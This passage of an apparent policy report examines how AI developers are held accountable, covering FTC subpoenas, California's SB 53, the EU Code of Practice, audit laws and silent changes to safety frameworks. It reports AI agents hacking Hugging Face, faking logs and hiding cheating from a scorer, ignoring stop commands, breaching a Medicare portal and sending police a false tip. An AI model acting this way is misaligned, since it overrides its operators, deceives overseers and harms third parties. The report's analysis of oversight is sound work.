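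At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards testified that the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites. How much that shows depends on how thorough the search was, and Anthropic had already learned that its searches could miss an incident. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that later in October Anthropic's models were caught trying to access government sites, and that one sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

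The table compares the three cases. The delay given for Anthropic runs until public disclosure, while the others run until the first notice to the victim.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 9 days from the start of the attack | 83 days | At least 91 days for the earliest |
| Who disclosed first | Hugging Face, without knowing the source | OpenAI to the agency, the Prime Minister to the public | Anthropic |
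| Forum | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a Senate inquiry | Australian parliamentary committee | FTC |
| Independent check | METR and Redwood Research, on seven agreed questions | Government task force and reviews | Transcripts gathered for METR |
| Remedy | Training pause, stronger isolation and monitoring, rules for stopping tests | Immediate notice in future, review of old tests | Higher risk rating, later a promise to embed outside evaluators |
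| Consequence so far | FTC subpoena | Public criticism and apology, legislation planned | FTC subpoena |

Hugging Face received the fastest notice and the most detailed explanation. It also had the most evidence of its own, which probably helped. The Medicare account came more slowly, but it led to the only public questioning.

### Inquiries in the United States

The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Two weeks later, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

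The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* describes FTC demands, each more than 50 pages long, for records on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also intends to make senior executives testify under oath. These powers give it access that METR and Redwood never had. For example, it can ask for the internal messages behind the decision of 27 June, and OpenAI cannot limit it to seven questions. The subpoenas do not establish that either company broke the law.

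Consumer protection law also fits these cases poorly. The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, so it might find that a company's marketing overstated its safety. That would help customers who had relied on the marketing, but Services Australia was not harmed as a customer of OpenAI. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested a more direct rule, under which developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests would be liable for harm from any resulting hacks. This rule would cover the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had asked the agent involved in the breach only to research medical spending.

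## Holding developers to commitments they write themselves

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, there were hardly any legal rules on how developers should keep such agents under control. Lawmakers who cannot yet write those rules can instead require developers to write their own and penalise any developer that breaks them. The developer knows its systems better than any official does and can revise its rules as the technology changes, but it also decides how much to promise.

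This design grew out of a voluntary pledge made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure severe risks, what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and how they would stay below it. Each company chose its own level and promised not to develop or release a model if it could not stay below that level. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, count twelve companies that had published a framework and six that had promised one but not produced it. Those six, which include Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, faced no penalty.

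### Who SB 53 covers

California made the practice compulsory for the largest developers through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

A frontier developer is one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any used for later fine-tuning. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the act's duties and all of its fines apply only to large developers, but smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents.

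The act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A case like the forty unwanted laptops falls far outside this definition.

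### What developers have to publish and report

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. These include the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, its security, its response to incidents, and the risk from models it uses internally, including models that get around oversight. The framework is one of four accounts the act requires.

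| Account | Who gives it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Large developers | Reviewed every year; material changes published within 30 days, with a justification | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
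| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The same office, or a suitable authority in an emergency |

The basic transparency report is undemanding. It includes the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. They can put all this in the system card they would probably have published anyway.

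The internal-use summaries matter more because they cover models that outsiders cannot examine. Legislators originally wanted the public to see these assessments too, but according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments limited them to confidential summaries. The emergency office can learn from these summaries about a model like Anthropic's Model 2 before anyone outside the company has used it, but the act gives the office no power to approve or stop the model's use.

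### Loss of control without a definition

SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control". The phrase appears in its list of critical safety incidents, which are:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

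The duty to report a loss of control therefore depends on whether somebody was hurt. If an agent ignored every stop command for a week but injured nobody, its developer would not have to report it unless the agent had also used deception in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could cover it. METR and Redwood Research found that some of the agents had faked log entries and that many were trying to hide their cheating from the test's scorer. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Oddly, the best-documented loss of control of 2026 is a borderline case under a law written with loss of control in mind. According to the Assembly's analysis, this is partly because late amendments narrowed some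 categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

OpenAI seems to think the act has a gap here. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This is a fair description of what OpenAI's own agents had done in July.

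The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time. The developer must report to the state, but the act doesn't require it to tell the victim. Even if the Medicare breach had counted as a critical safety incident, the developer could have reported it to California on time without telling the Australian agency that someone had been inside its portal.

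### Penalties, and the missing level of risk

A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework. Only California's attorney general can sue for this penalty. The late amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million. Even for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the publicity may well hurt more than the fine.

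The ban on false statements covers materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption makes sense in a field where honest experts get things wrong, but it means the state may have to find out what the company knew at the time.

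Much of that evidence is inside the company, so the act also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not retaliate against employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they have reasonable cause to report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An engineer who knows the company skipped a promised test is probably more likely to expose the omission than an outsider who reads the framework.

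SB 53 doesn't set a level of acceptable risk. It requires each developer to describe its thresholds but lets the developer choose them. A company could announce that it accepts a 5% chance of a catastrophe every year without breaking the act, as long as it covered the ten topics and kept to its framework. The legislature wrote in the act's introductory findings that public safety depends partly on developers taking care in proportion to foreseeable risks, but the attorney general can't fine a developer for ignoring those findings.

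### One missed test

The penalty for breaking a framework can fall on the more careful of two companies. For example, suppose two large developers use powerful AI agents internally. Developer A promises in its framework to test every month whether staff can shut the agents down, and in one year it misses one of the twelve tests. Developer B writes that it "may consider" shutdown tests where appropriate, and runs none. The table adds a third developer that lies, and shows what happens if A rewrites its promise.

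| Developer | What it promised | What it did | Exposure under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A test every month | Eleven tests | Up to $1 million for the missed test |
| B | It "may consider" tests | No tests | None for the lack of tests |
| C | A test every month | No tests, but reported twelve | Penalties for breaking its framework and for the false statement |
| A, the next year | "Periodic" tests | Eleven tests | None, if it published the new wording and a justification in time |

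A knows far more than B about whether its agents can be stopped, but only A has broken the law. The state might well not sue over one missed test, or might ask for a small penalty. A's lawyers would still have good reason to recommend switching to the word "periodic", and the act would let A make that change. SB 53 works well in C's case, because a company that fabricates tests is in more trouble than one that never promised any.

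Other pressures work in the opposite direction. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so if B's agents harmed someone, a court could still ask whether a reasonable developer would have tested the shutdown. Business customers may also prefer A. But these pressures act slowly, and a court would get involved only after the harm was done.

An early dispute was about this kind of wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as "high" in cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards that its framework required for such a model. According to a summary by the news aggregator AllMind AI, OpenAI answered that it had complied, because the model lacked long-range autonomy and so did not need the safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), the watchdog replied that OpenAI could not prove this,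 since an earlier and weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

Both sides disagreed about what OpenAI had meant by its own rule. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such provision for frameworks, so a developer may benefit from its own unclear drafting. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets". The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

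### New York's version

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* uses a comparison with New York's RAISE Act as a guide to where American policy is heading. The two laws have since become much more alike. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is vague, but a court would have decided what it meant, not the developer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's.

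Under New York's amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers still write their own safety rules. They have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed how much the twelve published frameworks commit companies to. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each framework scored between 0% (no mention) and 100% (an exemplary commitment) on each criterion. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will", so Developer B would have scored poorly.

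Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, using only promises that at least one company had already made. The low scores therefore shouldn't be dismissed as the result of an unrealistic test, even though few young industries could match nuclear power.

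Two of the weakest areas bear directly on control. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. On measures against loss of control, the highest score was 30% and nine companies scored 10% or less. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Frameworks did better on release decisions, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50% for explaining how the company would decide whether to release a model.

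Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks work better as tools for "internal iteration" than for external accountability. A company that is still learning how to manage a new risk reasonably wants room to experiment, and phrases like "as appropriate" provide it. But to hold the company accountable, outsiders need to know in advance what it will do, so that someone can later check whether it did. It is hard for one document to serve both purposes well, and laws such as SB 53 now rely on these frameworks for accountability.

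The scores measure documents rather than safety, so a company with excellent practices and a thin framework would score badly, and one that broke detailed promises could score well. The study gives xAI as an example of poor follow-through because the company released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. SaferAI also had interests of its own. It based the criteria on an earlier proposal by a team that included one of the study's co-authors, and it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. It disclosed its work for G42 and published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they agree.

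### Changes that developers do not announce

A score or an audit can become outdated as soon as the developer changes its framework. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied how much of this change developers disclosed in their announcements and changelogs. He collected the public versions of the same twelve companies' frameworks. Seven companies had at least two versions, and he compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment.

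He recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved each commitment, and noted any new ones. He counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. He then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would know about the change.

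If Developer A cut its shutdown tests from monthly to quarterly and said so, the change would count as announced. "We have updated our testing schedule" would be a partial announcement, because it mentions the schedule but not that tests are now less frequent. If A's account did not mention testing at all, the change would be silent.

Eight of the pairs came with some account of the revision, and these contained 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent and another 134 only partially announced. That gives two rates:

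- lenient: 118 / 392 = 30%
- strict: (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

The remaining four pairs were xAI's, and xAI had published no account of any of them.

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Under the strict measure, companies did not fully announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold for automated AI research partly by a doubling of the pace of progress. It later replaced that figure with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu does not claim that companies hide such changes on purpose, and the people who write a changelog may just be proudest of what they added.

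SB 53's duty to justify material changes does not solve this problem. A developer can give a good reason for revising its framework without listing everything it changed. The strict rate was 60% for revisions before the act took effect and 67% for those after, though with so few revisions the difference is weak evidence about the act's influence. Zhu proposes that developers should have to list each material change and its direction. The European Union's code of practice already asks for a changelog, but in his view a general one would satisfy it. His proposal would take developers very little work, since they know what they changed.

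The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. A version of Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding, and only Zhu himself and other Claude models checked his decisions. Because 165 of the 392 changes came from Anthropic's own revisions, an independent human coder would have been particularly valuable. The models' codings differed most on whether an announcement was full or partial, which affects the strict rate much more than the lenient one. The rates also depend on how finely a framework is divided. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, they fell to 49% and 20%, so even by the lowest figure, one changed section in five went unmentioned.

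### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic announced its most important change of 2026, which was to drop its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. The change was part of version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from 24 February. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

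Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened commitments it had made unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the less careful ones take the lead and nobody is safer. This may be right. A pledge that would damage the company without reducing the danger is a poor safety measure, and withdrawing it openly is more honest than keeping it and finding an excuse to break it later.

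The main objection is that competition was the reason to have a pledge. A company with a comfortable lead can pause without falling behind, so the pledge mattered most when a company had no such lead, and the new version exempts that situation. Stelling and colleagues, assessing an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, warned that companies that measure risk relative to their competitors could end up lowering standards together. Their warning fits this change well. If every developer commits to pausing only when it has a lead, at most one developer at a time can be required to pause.

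Of the 86 material changes Zhu found between versions 2.2 and 3.0, Anthropic did not announce 27 and only partially announced 31. It did not mention that it had removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document without saying in the announcement where they had gone. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, the largest.

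Zhu's proposed list of changes would have revealed the missing commitments, but it would not have saved the pause pledge, whose removal was already widely known. SB 53 could not have saved the pledge either, because the act lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new text and a justification. It is also unclear whether the pledge was ever enforceable, since Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework whose wording closely follows the act. The public could read Anthropic's reasons and disagree with them, but no forum could refuse the change.

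### The first lawsuits

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance on its first page. No one seems to have sued so far for the penalties in SB 53 itself, over either this incident or the Midas Project's allegation.

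The unfair competition claim still depends partly on what OpenAI said about itself. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. The nuisance claim doesn't require a broken promise. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that unsafe testing's potential harm outweighs its social value. If the court agrees, it will judge OpenAI's conduct by a standard the company did not write.

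The state wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works. It also wants any profits from the alleged misconduct and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of those cases as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the maximum penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. The state may count violations differently, but the orders would probably matter much more to OpenAI than the money.

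CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. This is a reasonable complaint about fairness but a weak defence. The state says it still doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

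Private groups cannot claim SB 53's penalties, so they too have turned to the general law. In November four organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking a court to order changes. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies know of no reliable way to control their systems. Its evidence includes the companies' own public warnings, such as Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. SB 53 penalises developers for misleading the public about such risks, but if candid warnings become the main evidence against the companies that publish them, the companies' lawyers will want them to publish fewer.

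## Holding developers to standards set by others

A California judge may eventually hold OpenAI to a standard it did not write, but that ruling would come long after the attack on Hugging Face. Regulators and standards bodies can set a standard in advance, though how much it helps depends on what it requires.

### Outcomes, processes and documents

An outsider can tell a developer what result to achieve, what work to do or what to write down. For the shopping assistant's stop button, the requirements might be:

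- **Outcome standard:** operators can stop all new orders within ten seconds in at least 99% of attempts.
- **Process standard:** the developer tests the button every month, and somebody outside the product team can block a release if a test fails.
- **Document standard:** the developer publishes a description of the button, the tests and their results.

A developer whose button takes four minutes could meet the document standard by disclosing the delay. The process standard would force the developer to discover the delay, but monthly tests provide limited evidence of reliability. If all twelve tests in a year succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. The outcome standard covers what the customer cares about, but the developer would need about 300 drills without a failure to demonstrate 99% reliability. Someone would also have to decide how busy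 or faulty the system should be during the drills. ISO/IEC TS 8200 gives guidance on such testing.

Lawmakers have mostly regulated the most advanced AI by requiring processes and documents. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to publish a framework and then do what it promised there.

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A model normally counts as one if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, developers that offer such models in the EU have had to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

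The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other independent experts led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. In a statement on the explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu, they call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Meta declined to sign it in 2025 but still has to comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way. Even for signatories, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

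According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires developers to always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities and harmful manipulation. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is close to the opposite of controllability as the first section defined it.

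Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, note that SB 53 and a bill in the US Senate also address loss of control. But SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it injures or kills someone, while the Code requires developers to examine the risk before anything has gone wrong.

### What the Code leaves to the developer

The Code requires a developer to show that the risk of losing control is acceptable, not to guarantee control. The developer chooses the criteria for judging this risk, but they must include measurable "risk tiers" based on what a model can do, with at least one tier the model has not reached. The developer must explain why its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin for errors in its tests and failures of its safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not proceed,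 and may have to withhold the model, restrict access to it or recall it.

Suppose two developers measure how often a model succeeds when testers tell it to break out of a closed environment. Developer A accepts a rate of up to 1%, and Developer B up to 5%. Both test the same model, which escapes in 12 of 1,000 attempts, or 1.2%. Both have measurable criteria and have followed the procedure, but A has to stop and improve its safeguards, while B can go ahead even if its safety margin halves its limit to 2.5%.

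| Subject | What the Code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Loss of control and three others always count | Which further risks are systemic |
| Acceptable risk | Criteria with a written justification | The level |
| Safety margin | There must be one | Its size |
| Tests | At least state of the art, including open-ended ones | Which tests to run |
| Release | None while the risk is unacceptable | Whether the risk is acceptable |
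| Changes to the framework | A changelog explaining how and why | How much detail to give |

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* counts it as progress that companies must determine the acceptable level of risk beforehand. It is progress, but developers can do this quite late. A developer has until two weeks before the model goes on the market to confirm its framework, when it probably knows most of its test results, and it can update the framework later. Regulators should therefore look closely at any risk tier that a developer changed shortly before a release.

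### The model report

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the developer justifies in detail its decision to accept the risk, describes how it made that decision, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These are the main elements of a safety case.

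The Code also requires evidence that companies usually keep private. The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random samples make it harder to show only flattering examples, but if a model misbehaved in 5% of runs, there would be a 77% chance that none of five samples showed it. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and usually should when the risk is loss of control, because the worst behaviour may also be the rarest.

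The public sees much less. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when needed to reduce risks. A user of the shopping assistant may therefore have to trust the AI Office to have properly read the report on the underlying model.

The timing leaves another gap. The report is due before a model goes on the market, so a model that a company only uses internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2, would not need one at that stage. The Code requires companies to assess risk throughout a model's life, including development, but California's quarterly summaries provide more regular information about internal use.

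### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

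The Commission comes closer to Bovens's idea of a forum than any other body discussed so far, because it can question a developer, judge its answers and impose serious consequences. Deciding when to use these powers will be difficult. Skipping the model report is an obvious breach, but if a developer submits a careful justification for a 5% escape rate, the AI Office has to argue that 5% is too high, and the Code contains no figure to support that argument.

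### Harmonised standards and ISO/IEC 42001

The EU normally fills such gaps with harmonised standards, technical documents that its official standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. The first harmonised standards for AI, meant for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, were due in 2025 but ran late.

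In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. An important reason was that companies would otherwise have had to comply before the standards were ready. General-purpose models are a separate matter, and their developers can rely on the Code until a harmonised standard exists.

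Companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The standard requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct its mistakes. An outside certification body checks the company against these requirements, which the company did not write, so the check counts as an audit in the strict sense.

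The certificate shows that a management system existed and met the standard when the auditor looked, not that any particular product is safe or that anyone can stop it. The company decides which activities the certificate covers and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It may leave out some of the standard's suggested controls if it justifies doing so. The maker of the shopping assistant could hold a valid certificate even if the assistant's stop button took four minutes to work, provided the company had assessed and accepted that risk.

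Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. Beginning four months later, the safeguards and logging on its contractor platforms were off for 11 months. The certifier may have done its work well, since the platforms may not have been in scope and an auditor checks only a sample of what a company does. But a customer would have been wrong to take the certificate as proof that Anthropic's safeguards were on.

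### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of advanced AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will need an audit every year from 2028.

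The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets the developer choose its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking.

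The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviation and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, so the officials who would have to act may not see everything the auditor wrote. Only the attorney general can sue, and penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

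The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work. That is true of internal controls, since a developer that promised monthly shutdown tests will have to show someone the records. But the auditor judges the developer mainly against the act and the framework it requires, which the developer writes.

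The previous section compared a developer that missed one of its twelve promised shutdown tests with one that promised nothing and tested nothing. An Illinois auditor would probably find that the first had substantially complied, and would describe the missed test. That is fairer than a simple pass or fail, but the second developer could still get the cleaner report.

In a survey of experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% agreed, depending on the area of risk, that independent audits of models before deployment would effectively reduce risk. Almost all considered such audits technically feasible. The survey is only indirect evidence for SB 315, because the Illinois auditor checks a company's compliance once a year and the company may release several models between audits.

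### California's auditors

On 9 September 2026 California adopted two laws about who may audit AI, but neither requires developers to be audited. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations". Applicants propose the tests and methods they would use, and the agency considers whether they are competent and independent. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, on grounds that include conflicts of interest and poor record-keeping.

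According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of the law covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law instead has the agency consider existing standards and convene working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This gives California a way to develop common criteria, but the law sets no deadline for doing so.

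SB 813 could still affect lawsuits. If an AI system harms someone, an audit under one of the standards identified by the agency is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. This is a sensible compromise because a developer gets some credit for a serious outside check but cannot use a certificate to block a claim by people its system harmed.

AB 1405 (CalMatters, 2026) regulates the auditors themselves. Anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law must register starting in 2029. Auditors may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. They must also disclose which matters they did not assess and where they lacked evidence or access. This disclosure is especially useful because readers otherwise tend to assume that an auditor looked at everything.

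The audit report goes to the company, and AB 1405 itself does not require publication. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This qualifier, which would hardly matter in a financial audit, may excuse auditors from applying any common standard when they assess loss of control.

A federal law may replace some of this work. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Licensing would make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient auditor, though the developer would still hire the auditor. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own only if the federal rules included audits at least roughly as strict as those Illinois requires.

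### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Companies have also promised outside checks that no law requires. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* of 12 September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this commitment.

Evaluators with permanent access could learn much more than those who visit once a year. METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator who was already there in May might have heard about the agents' message board and asked why the tests were continuing. But a company that invites evaluators can limit what they see or end the arrangement, and evaluators who share an office with the staff for months may become reluctant to embarrass them.

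The White House accord of 29 September adds an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. Trump later put Jay Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement to "self-police". No court can enforce it, so a company could reject its auditor's findings without breaking the law. If a company falsely told customers that it had followed the accord, the Federal Trade Commission might treat that as deception.

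The EU Code requires stronger outside access. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. Signatories cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report lacked this protection because Anthropic could have vetoed it.

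| Arrangement | Who appoints the outsider | What the outsider sees | Criteria | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The developer, under published selection criteria | The model, its reasoning and a version with few safeguards | Mostly the evaluator's own | The developer, and the Commission if it finds a breach |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | All materials reasonably needed, under security rules | The act and the developer's framework | The attorney general |
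| California, SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | What the two parties agree | Methods the organisation submitted to the state | The developer, and courts as evidence |
| California, AB 1405 | Usually the company under audit | Depends on the audit; the auditor must report gaps | Industry standards where they exist | The company; the state can remove the auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | What the developer allows | None set by law | The developer |
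| White House accord | Apparently the developer | What the developer allows | None set by law | Nobody with legal power under the accord |

In every row, the developer normally chooses its own examiner. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but those auditors apply accounting rules that the companies did not write.

### The case for leaving standards open

The most serious objection to fixed standards is that nobody yet measures control well enough. GPT-6 Astra exceeded its scope in 0% of cases in OpenAI's test but carried out unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of runs in the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios. Under a legal limit of 5%, the model would have passed or failed depending on which test the law named. A poor official test could be worse than none, because a pass would reassure people without good reason.

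Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument about auditors. According to Citizen Portal, which summarises public meetings, she called AB 1405 "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging the quality of AI audits. A supporter compared AI audits with audited financial statements. The comparison partly supports Bennett's argument, because financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to apply.

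Developers can already measure some parts of control. They can time a shutdown, check whether software enforces a spending limit, and calculate the share of an agent's work that they monitor. A standard can start with these measurements. It can also cover conduct that needs no new science, such as telling Services Australia about a breach within days instead of months.

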